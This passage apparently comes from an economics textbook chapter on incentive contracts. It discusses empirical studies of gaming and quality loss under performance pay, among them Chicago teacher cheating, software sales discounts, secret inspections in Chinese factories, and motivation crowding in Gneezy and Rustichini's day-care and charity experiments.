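In the model, the analyst knows which actions are useful, but in a real school or sales office, gaming and hard work both raise the measured result. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find an effect that only one of them would produce.

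### Altered answers in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who cheated on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam that Chicago's public schools gave every May. They had each pupil's answer to each question from 1993 to 2000, for more than 40,000 classroom-years in grades three to seven. Staff at each school could change answers because they collected the sheets and "cleaned" them, erasing stray marks and darkening faint answers, before sending them to the central office.

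The researchers expected cheating to leave two traces. One is a large rise in a class's scores followed by a small rise or a fall the next year, because pupils do not keep knowledge that they never had. A good teacher's pupils should keep more of their gains. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain against all others in the same subject, grade and year, on a scale from 0 to 1, and computed

(this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)².

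The squares give extra weight to extreme cases.

The other trace is an odd pattern of answers. The simplest way to cheat is to change many pupils' answers to the same run of questions, so the researchers searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to occur by chance. They also measured how closely pupils' answers matched across the whole test, whether they matched much more closely on some questions than on others, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right. In one suspect classroom, many pupils gave identical answers to a run of questions in the middle of the test. The class had gained 1.7 grade levels in a year, against a normal gain of one, and its scores fell the following year.

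Suspicious answers and large swings in scores can each occur innocently, and across most classrooms the two were only weakly related. But large swings suddenly became far more common among the classrooms with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt used this excess to estimate that cheating occurred in 1.1% to 2.1% of classrooms on any one test, depending on their cutoff for a suspicious result, and in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms on at least one of the four tests in a year.

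The estimate assumes that the weak relationship would have continued among the most suspicious classrooms if nobody had cheated. The researchers tested the method on simulated data. It detected no cheating when they shuffled pupils at random into imaginary classes, and it wrongly flagged an excellent teacher who raised the scores of half her class by six questions only 2% of the time. But it often missed cheating. It detected a teacher who changed three answers for a quarter of the class only 4% of the time, so the true rate of cheating was probably higher than the estimate.

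The best evidence came from a retest in spring 2002. The school system let the researchers choose more than 100 classrooms to take another version of the exam a few weeks after the first, under conditions that ruled out cheating. The table shows each group's average gain since the previous spring, in the exam's units.

| Classrooms | Subject | Gain on the first test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
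| Large gains and suspicious answers | Reading | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains and suspicious answers | Maths | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | Reading | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | Maths | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | Reading | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | Maths | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Chosen at random | Combined | 14.5 | 12.2 |

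The average gain across all Chicago classrooms was 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in maths. In classes with large gains and suspicious answers, the gains fell to about that level on the retest. Classes with equally large maths gains but ordinary answers kept nearly all of their gains, which makes it hard to argue that the method simply picked out good teachers. In classes with suspicious answers and unremarkable gains, pupils had learned about half as much as usual, which cheating seems to have hidden.

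Jacob and Levitt also compared cheating before and after a change in incentives. In 1996 a new head of the school system began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading. Schools on probation could be closed and their staff dismissed or reassigned. The system also began requiring pupils in certain grades to reach a minimum score to be promoted. In the average classroom, the two policies had no statistically significant effect on cheating. In classrooms one standard deviation below the average in achievement, one policy raised the cheating rate by 0.43 percentage points and the other by about 0.65, from a base of 1.1%. Classes well above the average, which were at little risk from either policy, showed no significant change.

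These were mild incentives for teachers. The authorities closed no elementary school on probation during the period, and holding pupils back did not directly affect anyone's pay.

Teachers also cheated more when the benefit was larger or cheating was easier. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of pupils whose scores counted officially made cheating about 20% more likely. Classes that combined two grades were 65% less likely to cheat, probably because their pupils sat different papers and a teacher would have needed two sets of answers. Teachers cheated most for pupils somewhat below the national average, whom a few extra marks could lift over the line that decided probation. This matches Baker's 1992 model, in which agents direct their effort to where it raises the measure.

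In the three-action example, if altering answers were four times as costly to the teacher, she would do a quarter as much of it at any given α. The authority could then raise α from 0.67 to 0.89, and the joint gain would also rise to 0.89. Jacob and Levitt thought that ordinary safeguards, like those on American college entrance exams, could stop most of this cheating cheaply. They were less hopeful about gaming in general, and cited other researchers' findings that schools fed pupils more calories on test days and suspended disruptive pupils during the exam period.

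Their study does not settle whether Chicago's reforms did more good than harm. Cheating affected a small minority of classrooms, and the retest showed that many large gains were real.

### Sales timed to the fiscal year

Sales targets can lead sellers to hold orders back for the next period, and a seller who is just short of her target can persuade a customer to sign early. The firm then pays more in bonuses without selling more.

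In 1998, the economist Paul Oyer looked for this behaviour in the sales of American manufacturers. Because companies end their fiscal years in different months, he could separate the effect of the fiscal year from seasonal changes in demand. Sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year than in the middle, and lower at the beginning. The rise and fall were roughly equal, as they would be if sellers had mostly moved orders between fiscal years. Prices also varied over the fiscal year, which suggests that sellers were offering customers something in return for changing when they ordered.

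But Oyer had totals for whole firms and could not see the contracts. Salespeople who worked as hard as they could until December and rested in January would produce a similar rise and fall, and the extra work in December would be real. Oyer listed changes in effort among the possible causes.

Better data can change conclusions about how much bonuses affect the timing of sales. Monthly records from a Fortune 500 maker of office products cover 2,570 salespeople from 1999 to 2001, along with the terms of their pay, which included quarterly bonuses, a larger annual bonus and a higher commission rate for those who passed the annual target. The firm also sold through independent dealers, whose pay gave them no reason to bunch sales at the end of a quarter, so their sales show how much of the bunching came from customers' own buying habits.

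When the analysis included the quarterly bonuses, the January fall in revenue was only 41% of the December rise, and there was no significant fall after the quarterly bonuses. An analysis that allowed only for the end of the year seemed to confirm Oyer's reading. It showed revenue rising by about 20% in December, though this was not statistically significant, and falling by about 29% in January. But it counted the busy last months of the other quarters as normal, so it set the normal level too high and found a smaller December rise.

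If salespeople had only shifted orders, each rise would have been followed by an equal fall. At this firm, the bonuses seem mainly to have produced more work, with some shifting of orders at the end of the year. Tired salespeople may also sell less in January, so the 41% is not a precise measure of gaming.

### Discounts in software sales

Prices are another way to tell gaming from effort. Business software can take months or years to sell, the salesperson has some control over the price, and commission rates usually climb steeply with the salesperson's total for the quarter. The schedule in *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013) pays 2% on sales of $100,000, 5% at $500,000, 8% at $1 million and up to 25% at $8 million.

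If each commission rate applies to the whole quarter's sales, a seller who closes a $500,000 deal in each of two quarters earns $50,000. If she closes both in the same quarter, she earns $80,000. She can therefore gain $30,000 by getting one customer to sign sooner or later than they otherwise would, and a discount is the obvious way to do it. The firm bears almost all the cost of the discount, because she would have received only a few per cent of that money as commission.

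Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading software vendor with a commission scheme of this kind. According to Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, the data covered close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. The average deal was around $350,000 and the average discount was over 30%.

Larkin calculated how much more or less the seller would have earned by closing each deal one quarter earlier or later. Sellers timed their deals to increase their commissions, and agreed to much lower prices in quarters when they stood to gain from closing. He estimated that this mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue.

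A seller who only worked harder near a deadline might close more deals but would not need to charge less for them. The vendor might have had its own reasons to charge some customers less, but Larkin's checks indicated that this did not explain the pattern.

An industry veteran who commented on Kwak's article blamed managers instead. In his experience, executives press for sales before the end of every quarter, and a salesperson can rarely give a 30% discount without their approval. Customers have also learned to wait for the end of the quarter. This may well explain part of the rise in discounts at that time, but it less easily explains discounts that depend on the individual seller's commission, since executives would press all sellers at once.

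The 6% to 8% cost also leaves out any benefit from the commission scheme. Kwak, who had worked for two software companies, pointed out that steep commissions may make people work hard enough to cover the loss. Larkin suggested that such schemes might also attract overconfident salespeople, who work harder than their real chance of reaching the top rates justifies. The study does not show what the vendor would have earned under a flat commission.

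How much gaming a contract produces also depends on what the agent can do. Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *Kinks as Goals*, studied small teams in retail shops whose pay combined a bonus with commission rates that jumped as sales rose, much as at Larkin's vendor. Shop staff can hardly ask a customer to come back next month, and the teams responded to a bonus within reach as standard models of work effort predict. The software sellers faced similar rewards but could also change when a customer bought, which harmed their employer.

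### Mistaking the measure for the goal

A teacher who alters an answer sheet knows that her pupils have learned nothing from it. People can also pursue a measure and neglect the goal in good faith. The accounting researchers Choi, Hecht and Tayler call this surrogation, in which a manager loses sight of the goal that a measure stands for and treats the measure as the goal.

Suppose a hotel wants satisfied guests and pays its manager based on a guest survey that covers the lobby and the breakfast but not noise. The manager might game the survey by giving it only to guests who seem pleased. A manager who surrogates, or sincerely mistakes a good survey score for guest satisfaction, redecorates the lobby and leaves the thin walls alone.

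In an experiment published in 2012, Choi, Hecht and Tayler asked participants to act as managers in a company with a stated strategy and measures of how well it was doing. Participants paid on a single measure were more inclined to treat it as the strategy itself, a tendency called surrogation, than those paid on several measures of the same aim. Perhaps people paid on several imperfect measures find it easier to remember that none of them is the aim. In a follow-up published in 2013, the same researchers found less surrogation among people who had helped choose the strategy.

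The evidence for surrogation is thinner than the evidence on cheating and discounts. Both experiments come from one team and used invented business cases, so they show that surrogation can happen but not how common it is in real jobs. It would also be hard to detect there. If a teacher drilled her class on test questions because she had come to think of the score as learning, Jacob and Levitt's method would not detect it, since her pupils would have given their own answers.

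Surrogation can also make gaming persist after the principal removes the incentive. A manager who has come to see the survey score as guest satisfaction itself would keep pursuing a higher score under a fixed wage. In Baker's model, by contrast, the agent always knows which actions are useless and takes them only for the pay, so gaming stops as soon as α returns to zero.

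## What paying for quantity does to quality

A firm that pays by the piece counts the units each worker makes. A worker can raise that count by working harder or by taking less care over each unit, and the firm can't tell from the count which the worker did. In the multitask model, quantity is the measured task and care is the unmeasured one. If the two compete for effort, a higher piece rate makes the worker less careful.

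This prediction is hard to test. An employer that can check quality cheaply will usually reward good work or charge workers for bad work. Company records of quality therefore come mostly from jobs where workers know that someone is checking. Even if pay does not depend on the check, a worker who hopes to keep her job has a reason to stay careful. Researchers who find no loss of quality in such records have learned little about jobs where nobody checks. To study those jobs, they need a measure of quality that the workers do not know about.

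### Secret inspectors in Chinese factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) obtained such a measure by hiring inspectors to secretly check factory workers' output. The working-paper version (2015) gives the detailed results. The experiment covered 126 workers at five clock and electronics makers in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. They did simple jobs such as packing GPS attachments or wedging components into clock modules.

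Managers already recorded how much each worker produced. But they inspected at most 5% of the goods and kept no record of who had made the ones they inspected, so a careless worker was unlikely to be caught. The researchers' inspectors checked every unit, either in a separate room or after the workers had left, and recorded how many defects each worker made in each hour. The managers kept the experiment secret from the workers.

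Sessions typically lasted three days. After a baseline round, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for the next round, which lasted six to eight hours. The others received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. The groups then swapped, so every worker did both a bonus round and a control round.

The bonus paid a piece rate for output above an hourly target, on top of normal pay. In one clock factory, the target was 700 units and the rate was 0.2 yuan per unit. A worker who made 720 units in an hour with a three-minute break was working at 758 units an hour, and so earned a bonus of 11.6 yuan. The targets were on average 24% above normal output, and the bonuses came to about 40% of base pay.

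Three of the factories normally paid a flat hourly wage and the other two paid mainly piece rates. The table shows simple averages from 2,272 hourly observations. The defect rate is the number of defects divided by the number of defects the worker could have made, since one unit can go wrong in several ways.

| Normal pay | Round | Units per hour | Defect rate | Hours in which workers reached the target |
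|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | Baseline | 67.8 | 1.904% | 7.9% |
| Flat wage | Control | 89.4 | 2.367% | 51.1% |
| Flat wage | Bonus | 117.1 | 3.161% | 87.1% |
| Piece rate | Baseline | 568.1 | 0.132% | 14.6% |
| Piece rate | Control | 575.5 | 0.123% | 23.2% |
| Piece rate | Bonus | 594.7 | 0.125% | 30.5% |

The bonus and control rounds are the best to compare, because they were equally long within each session and both began with a letter. When Hong and colleagues compared each worker's output with her own in other rounds, the bonus raised output by 16.2% more than the control letter did. The difference was 29.0% for workers on flat wages and 3.7% for those on piece rates.

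The bonus raised the defect rate by 72.4% relative to the control round, estimated by the same method. The increase was 97.0% among flat-wage workers but was not statistically significant among piece-rate workers.

These percentages probably exaggerate the loss of quality. The researchers used the logarithm of the defect rate, but about a quarter of the hourly observations had no defects. Zero has no logarithm, so they added one ten-millionth to every rate. On this scale, going from no defects to a rate of 1% counts more than ten times as much as going from 1% to 2%, so the result depends heavily on how many hours were free of defects. In the simple averages, flat-wage workers' defect rate was about a third higher under the bonus than in the control round. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the researchers reached the same qualitative conclusions when they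 used the defect rate itself.

A manager might still accept this exchange. In the averages above, the bonus led each flat-wage worker to make about 28 more units an hour. If each unit could go wrong in only one way, the worker also made about 1.6 more defects an hour. If each could go wrong at five steps, as at the factory that made alarms, the increase was about 8. These figures combine different products and are only a rough guide, but Hong and colleagues also found that output net of defects rose. That calculation treats a defect as no worse than a wasted unit, but a faulty alarm that reaches a customer may cost the firm far more.

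### Speed or neglect

In the control round, flat-wage workers produced about 21% more after receiving the letter of thanks than they had in the baseline round, and the comparison within workers showed no increase in defects. This is some evidence that people who are trying to avoid mistakes can work faster without making more of them.

The increase was about as large for workers who had not yet had the bonus as for those who had, so it was not just a habit left over from the bonus round. The researchers suggest that workers responded to the attention. Without the control letter, an evaluator would have attributed this increase to the bonus too, and reported a gain of about 50% for flat-wage workers instead of 29%.

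But the bonus pushed output higher still, and mistakes may start to rise only at those speeds. The experiment doesn't show whether a worker decided to be less careful or tried to keep up her standards and failed. Either way, the bonus causes the firm to lose quality. The multitask model doesn't distinguish between the two either, since it requires only that care takes more effort as the worker speeds up.

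### Why normal pay makes a difference

Hong and colleagues argue that a quantity bonus should harm quality less when workers are already paid for each extra unit. Let t₁ be the worker's effort on quantity, t₂ her care, and α her total pay for one more unit, including any bonus. As with the teacher's basic skills and reasoning, each extra unit of t₁ reduces t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂, whatever her normal pay.

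In the model, piece-rate workers therefore also become somewhat less careful. To predict that their care falls by less, the researchers had to add the assumption that the marginal cost of speed rises more and more steeply. In the earlier teacher example it rose at a steady rate, so increasing the bonus by 0.5 had the same effect on her teaching whatever the bonus was to begin with. The stronger assumption is reasonable in a factory because a worker who is already fast has few easy ways to speed up.

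Suppose the worker's cost is

C = t₁³/3 + t₁²/8 + t₂²/2 + t₁t₂/2 − 2t₁ − 2t₂.

Solving her two conditions, C₁ = α and C₂ = 0, gives t₁ = √(1 + α) and t₂ = 2 − t₁/2. On a flat wage, α is 0, so she supplies 1 unit of quantity and 1.5 of care. With a bonus of 3, she supplies 2 units of quantity and 1 of care. A worker whose normal piece rate is 3 already supplies those amounts, and the same bonus moves her to about 2.65 and 0.68. The bonus therefore adds 1 unit of quantity and removes 0.5 units of care for the flat-wage worker, compared with about 0.65 and 0.32 for the piece-rate worker.

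The example also shows that piece rates can reduce care even when workers respond little to a new bonus. The piece-rate worker's care falls less because she had already cut back before the bonus arrived. In the factories, piece-rate workers had much lower defect rates than flat-wage workers, but this does not count against the model because the two groups did different jobs.

The difference in jobs also weakens the comparison between the two groups. The researchers assigned the bonus at random, but the factories had chosen which workers earned piece rates and which earned a flat wage. All the piece-rate workers made small clock parts, at about one every six seconds, while the flat-wage workers mostly packed or finished products at a much slower pace. Managers thought the workers in both groups were basically similar, but someone who already makes a part every six seconds may have little room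 to speed up under any pay scheme.

The bonus may also have given piece-rate workers a weaker incentive. Their targets were only 15% to 23% above normal output, compared with 23% to 38% for flat-wage workers, but piece-rate workers reached their targets in less than a third of the hours in the bonus round. Someone far below the target earns no bonus for making one more unit, and the model's prediction applies only to workers who pass the target. Excluding workers who did not reach the target in any round left the main results unchanged, which partly answers this concern.

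On the logarithmic scale, piece-rate workers' defect rate was about 49% higher under the bonus than in the control round, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Their simple averages were almost the same in both rounds. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that quality fell among flat-wage workers, but much weaker evidence that it held steady among piece-rate workers.

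### Jobs in which quality holds or improves

The best-known study of piece rates was done at a firm where careless work cost the workers money. In 1994 and 1995, the Safelite Glass Corporation, which fitted car windscreens across the United States, moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate of about $20 per windscreen, while guaranteeing them roughly their old hourly pay. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per worker rose by 44% and profits also rose. About half of the increase in output came from the same people fitting more windscreens. Much of the rest came from changes in the workforce, since the new scheme suited fast workers better than slow ones.

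A badly fitted windscreen usually breaks soon afterwards, and the firm could tell who had fitted it. The installer then had to replace it in his own time and pay for the new glass before taking any more paid jobs. Suppose the glass costs $150, the installer earns $20 per windscreen, and hurrying raises the chance of a breakage by five percentage points. Each breakage costs him $170 in glass and lost pay, so hurrying costs him an average of $8.50 per windscreen, a large part of what he earns. In the multitask model, this rule amounts to paying for care as well as speed.

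Under a second system, Safelite assigned the repair at random to someone in the same shop, who did it without pay. Everyone knew who had done the original job, so installers had a reason to pressure careless colleagues.

Lazear's study is therefore consistent with the factory experiment. It shows how much a piece rate can achieve when faults appear quickly and the firm can trace them. The Fujian workers faced no such penalty for packing clocks badly.

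Other experiments have found that piece rates improve quality even without a penalty. In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) found that temporary workers on piece rates did higher-quality work than those on fixed wages. They suggest that new workers do not know how closely an employer can check their work, but infer from a piece rate that the employer is good at monitoring, and so take more care. Workers can infer this because an employer that could not detect bad work would be unwise to pay by the piece.

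This explanation depends on the temporary workers' inexperience. The factory workers in Fujian knew from daily experience that managers inspected few goods and did not trace faults. A temporary worker might learn the same about her employer after a few months, and might then stop taking extra care.

Generous pay can also improve quality if workers want to return the favour. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment by Tanjim Hossain and King King Li in which people on a high piece rate did better work, although their pay depended only on quantity. In another, by Min-Taec Kim and Robert Slonim, a high flat wage led people to enter data more accurately but no faster. The bonus in the Chinese factories was also generous, yet the flat-wage workers made more mistakes. Any wish to return the favour evidently did not outweigh the reward for speed.

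### Teachers, professors and doctors

Public services provide a harder test because much of their value appears late or is difficult to measure. In *Teacher Incentives* (2010), Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer studied a programme in rural Kenya. A charity chose 50 of 100 primary schools at random and offered their teachers prizes worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary if their pupils did well in government exams. The programme gave low scores to pupils who missed the exams, to discourage schools from keeping weak pupils away.

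In the second year, pupils in the prize schools scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher in the government exams than pupils elsewhere. They did no better in an exam that did not count towards the prizes, and the gains did not last after the programme ended. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. The proportion of pupils taking the exams also rose, although as many dropped out of school as before.

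Hong and colleagues count this among the experiments that found no harm to unrewarded results, and scores in the other exam indeed did not fall. The extra preparation sessions seem to have come on top of normal lessons. But the authority would have gained little lasting value for its money. The Kenyan result therefore fits Baker's model of gaming better than the multitask model.

An experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had better results. Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman reported in 2011 that bonuses for teachers raised pupils' scores after two years by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. Scores also rose in science and social studies, which did not count towards the bonuses, probably because a child who reads and calculates better also learns more in other subjects. In the multitask model's terms, the rewarded and unrewarded subjects were complements.

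University professors divide their time between research and teaching, which compete more directly. In *Multi-Task Agents and Incentives*, Marta De Philippis (2021) examined what happened when Bocconi University in Milan greatly strengthened its rewards for research. Professors did more research and their teaching got worse. The effects were stronger among weaker researchers, who probably had to give up more time to meet the new standard. Concern about careers contributed more to the effects than money did.

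The reform also changed who stayed at Bocconi. Weaker researchers tended to leave, and because they were on average also weaker teachers, their departure helped teaching. A university that considered only the professors who stayed would overestimate the damage to teaching. In Lazear's study, the incentive also changed who worked at the firm, so the full effect of an incentive on quality can differ from its effect on any one person's work.

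Some of the clearest evidence on doctors comes from a reform that weakened the reward for quantity. Hospital specialists in Quebec used to receive a fee for each service. From 1999 they could choose a mixed scheme with a fixed daily payment and lower fees. Etienne Dumont and colleagues (2008), in *Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives*, found that doctors who switched provided 6.15% fewer billable services and spent 2.57% fewer hours with patients. They spent 3.81% more time on each service, and 7.9% more on teaching and administration, which the old scheme had not paid for.

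The multitask model predicts this pattern when α falls. The benefit to patients is less clear. Longer appointments may be better, but time is only a rough indicator of quality, and the hospitals treated fewer cases. The doctors also chose whether to switch, and those who expected to gain from slower work were more likely to do so, so the researchers had to correct for that choice statistically.

Paying doctors for measured quality has not always changed much either. Kathleen Mullen, Richard Frank and Meredith Rosenthal (2010) studied a large Californian programme that rewarded medical groups for measures such as screening rates. They found neither a major improvement in the rewarded measures nor noticeable harm to the others. In the model, a weak incentive would also have little effect, so the study gives little reason to think a stronger one would be safe.

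### What reviews of many studies can show

Reviews that combine many studies consistently find that financial incentives raise quantity, but their findings on quality differ. Douglas Jenkins and colleagues (1998), in *Are Financial Incentives Related to Performance?*, combined 47 results from 39 studies. They found a correlation of 0.34 between incentives and quantity, corrected for measurement error, but no reliable relationship between incentives and quality. If half the people in a study received an incentive, that correlation would correspond to a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations between the two groups. This is about twice the average that Bandiera and colleagues found, though they sometimes compared stronger incentives with weaker ones rather than with none.

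Only a handful of those 47 results concerned quality. An average near zero from so few results could mean that incentives rarely affect quality, or that they improve it in some jobs and damage it in others.

Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford (2014) reviewed 40 years of research, with 183 samples and more than 200,000 people, to compare how well incentives and intrinsic motivation predict performance. Intrinsic motivation is the wish to do a task for its own sake. Incentives predicted quantity better than intrinsic motivation did, but predicted quality less well. Intrinsic motivation had a correlation of 0.35 with quality and 0.26 with quantity.

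These are correlations, and people who do a job well may come to enjoy it more, so the review does not show that a quantity bonus lowers quality. It does suggest that an employer who needs careful work depends heavily on motives that a quantity bonus does not reward. If payment weakened those motives, as research on motivation crowding suggests it sometimes does, quality would suffer even if producing more units took no time away from careful work.

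In contrast to Jenkins and colleagues, Yannik Garbers and Udo Konradt (2014) found in their review of individual and team incentives that individual incentives had a larger effect on measures of quality than on measures of quantity. The results may differ because incentives can reward quality itself. A student who earns a dollar for each correct answer has a reason to be accurate, unlike a clock worker who earns a bonus for each extra clock.

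An average over both kinds of study cannot test the multitask model. A review could test it by including only experiments that paid for quantity, measured quality separately, and recorded whether the workers knew that quality was being measured. Few experiments meet all three conditions, which is why the Chinese study matters so much despite having only 126 workers.

### When quality falls

It seems to matter a great deal whether anyone can trace bad work to the person who did it. Hossain and List (2012) had earlier tested quantity bonuses in one of the five Chinese factories, on tasks whose quality managers could observe. Hong and colleagues, who include Hossain and List, report that those workers did not trade quality for quantity. The tasks were different, so visibility may not explain the whole contrast, but the workforce and management were much the same.

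In an experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics*, Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and Laszlo Sandor paid some of the journal's referees, the academics who assess papers before publication, for submitting their reports before a deadline. The reports arrived sooner. According to Hong and colleagues, the referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their reports to the papers' authors, who did not, became slightly shorter. This suggests a small loss of quality in the anonymous part of the work, though length is a crude measure.

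Noticing poor work protects quality only if someone acts on it. Bad teaching is much easier to notice than a badly packed clock, because universities can survey students about their professors and colleagues hear complaints. Teaching at Bocconi still got worse, because careers there had come to depend more on research.

The unmeasured part of the work must also compete with the measured part, as care did with speed in the Chinese factories. An employer can often judge this by asking what a worker would stop doing to produce one more unit. A bonus puts quality at risk if she would stop checking her work, but quality is fairly safe if she would only chat or rest less.

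A quantity bonus also does little harm to quality if workers already take as little care as they can get away with, like the teacher who got no satisfaction from teaching. Flat-wage workers in Fujian could still speed up and become less careful, and the bonus led them to do both. A firm that moves from a fixed wage to a strong quantity incentive therefore has the most output to gain and, unless it can trace bad work, the most quality to lose.

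## How payment can weaken the wish to do a task

In the Fujian factories, the bonus drew effort from one task to another, but motivation crowding can happen with only one task. A person who solves puzzles for fun, or collects for a charity out of duty, may put in less effort once they are paid for it. The models so far cannot explain this, because in them pay simply adds to the agent's existing reasons.

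### Small payments to students

Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *Pay Enough*, gave 160 students at the University of Haifa a test of 50 reasoning and computation problems, chosen so that scores would depend mostly on effort. Everyone received 60 shekels (about $16) for attending. One group of 40 was told nothing about further payment, and the other three groups earned money for each correct answer. The lowest rate was 0.1 shekels, or about 3 US cents, so a student who answered every question correctly would have earned less than $1.50 extra.

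| Payment per correct answer | Average correct answers | Students with fewer than 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 6 of 40 |
| 0.1 shekels | 23.1 | 11 of 40 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 of 40 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 of 40 |

Students on the lowest rate, 0.1 shekels, did worse than students who earned nothing extra. Much of the drop came from people who hardly tried. Among those with at least 16 correct answers, the averages were 33.1 without payment and 30.7 at the lowest rate, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the small payment had no effect, a gap as large as the one between the full groups would still arise by chance about 9% of the time. The improvement from 0.1 shekels to 1 shekel is much more certain, but it shows only that the higher rate worked better than the lower one.

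The second experiment used a task with a moral purpose. On certain days in Israel, pairs of high-school pupils go door to door collecting for a charity. Gneezy and Rustichini told 90 pairs how important the collection was and said they would publish the amount each pair raised. They offered a third of the pairs no payment, another third 1% of the takings, and the rest 10%. The researchers funded these commissions themselves, according to Zviran's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay At All*, a consultancy's summary of the study, so the payments took nothing from the charity.

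The unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels, the pairs on 1% collected 154, and the pairs on 10% collected 219. The difference between the unpaid pairs and the pairs on 1% was again of borderline significance, while the pairs on 10% did not differ significantly from the unpaid pairs. Nine of the 30 pairs on 1% collected nothing, compared with three of the unpaid pairs. The average pair on 1% earned about 40 US cents to share. If the charity had paid the 10% itself, it would have kept about 197 shekels per pair, less than the average it received from the unpaid pairs.

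*Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024) reproduced the central result in a larger experiment with 245 pairs of pupils. Pairs on a 1% commission again collected less than pairs with no incentive. The new experiment also separated payment from non-monetary incentives, which the original had combined. Only some pairs heard about the importance of the task and received public recognition, and they collected more than the pairs on either commission.

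People who set rewards seem not to expect this effect. Gneezy and Rustichini offered 53 other students 1 shekel for every correct answer that a test-taker gave, and let them choose whether to give the test-taker 0.1 shekels of it as an incentive. Forty-six chose to do so. At the average scores above, each would have kept 20.8 shekels instead of 28.4.

### The price effect and the motivation effect

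A small change to the one-task model can produce this pattern. Effort t again costs the agent t²/2, but she now values each unit of effort at m, because she enjoys the task or thinks it right to do it. Suppose that any payment, however small, lowers this value by k. Under a piece rate α she maximises (α + m − k)t − t²/2, so she chooses

t = m + α − k,

compared with t = m if nobody pays her. The price effect, α, raises her effort and the motivation effect, k, lowers it. Payment therefore increases effort only if α is greater than k.

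Let m be 10 and k be 3. She supplies 10 units of effort without payment, 7.5 at a rate of 0.5, 10 at a rate of 3 and 12 at a rate of 5. A small payment is risky because it causes the full loss of motivation but induces little effort to offset it. A large payment can also be poor value. At a rate of 5, the principal pays 60 for 12 units, only 2 more than it would get for free, so each additional unit costs 30. If the payment then stops and her motivation does not recover, her effort falls to 7.

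Motivation might instead fade gradually as pay rises. Effort would then fall only where each extra unit of α reduces motivation by more than one unit. Gneezy and Rustichini favour a sudden change at zero, and suggest that people judge a task differently as soon as anyone mentions money. But they tested only one rate close to zero in each experiment, which is too few to establish the shape of the curve.

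Whether a payment counts as small depends on k. Gneezy and Rustichini give the example of a professor who is paid an extra $200 a month for moving to a smaller office and resents this more than getting no compensation. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee (1997) asked Swiss citizens whether they would accept a nuclear waste site near their homes. About 51% said yes, but only 25% did when offered compensation of thousands of francs a year. These were survey answers, but they suggest that even a large payment can be too small when people feel strongly about their duty.

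Payment cannot reduce an agent's own motivation if she has none, so k cannot exceed m. Few people would pick fruit or do factory work without pay, which may be why piece rates raised output so reliably among the fruit pickers and factory workers in the experiments that Bandiera and colleagues pooled.

### The day-care fine

A fine for being late is also a payment for being on time, since a punctual parent saves the money. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded how often parents were late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child who had not been collected. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who arrived ten or more minutes late. They withdrew it twelve weeks later without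 explanation.

The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week, calculated from the published counts.

| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, first weeks of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, later weeks of the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, after the fine ended | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups more than doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. A parent who came half an hour late paid a fine roughly equal to the market price of the extra care, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

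The study's title refers to one explanation, that the fine turned a favour into a service. Parents had felt they should not take advantage of a teacher's patience, but once there was a fine, they could buy extra time without guilt. This effect is called motivation crowding. It does not explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, so Gneezy and Rustichini add a further social norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity".

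Their other explanation assumes that parents are entirely selfish. The contract did not state what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have feared a serious penalty, such as their child's expulsion. The fine showed them that the owner was lenient, and its removal did not change that belief. This explanation also fits the timing better. Lateness dipped slightly in the first week of the fine and then rose over about a month, as it would if parents were testing how much lateness the centre would tolerate. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data cannot rule out either explanation, so the most famous example of motivation crowding may instead show parents learning that the penalty for lateness was mild.

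A fine had the opposite effect in a French town. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) studied Asnières-sur-Seine, which in January 2013 began fining parents who picked up their children late from its 32 municipal centres. Late pick-ups fell from an average of 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents beforehand and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude the children of persistent offenders.

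Either explanation of the Haifa result can account for this success. The appeal to parents' consideration for the staff may have protected their sense of duty, and the threat of exclusion meant that parents could not assume the fine was the worst penalty. The French evidence is also weaker, because the town introduced the fine in every centre at once, so there were none left for comparison. Its parents were already unusually punctual before the fine, arriving late for about 0.6% of pick-ups, compared with roughly 5% in Haifa.

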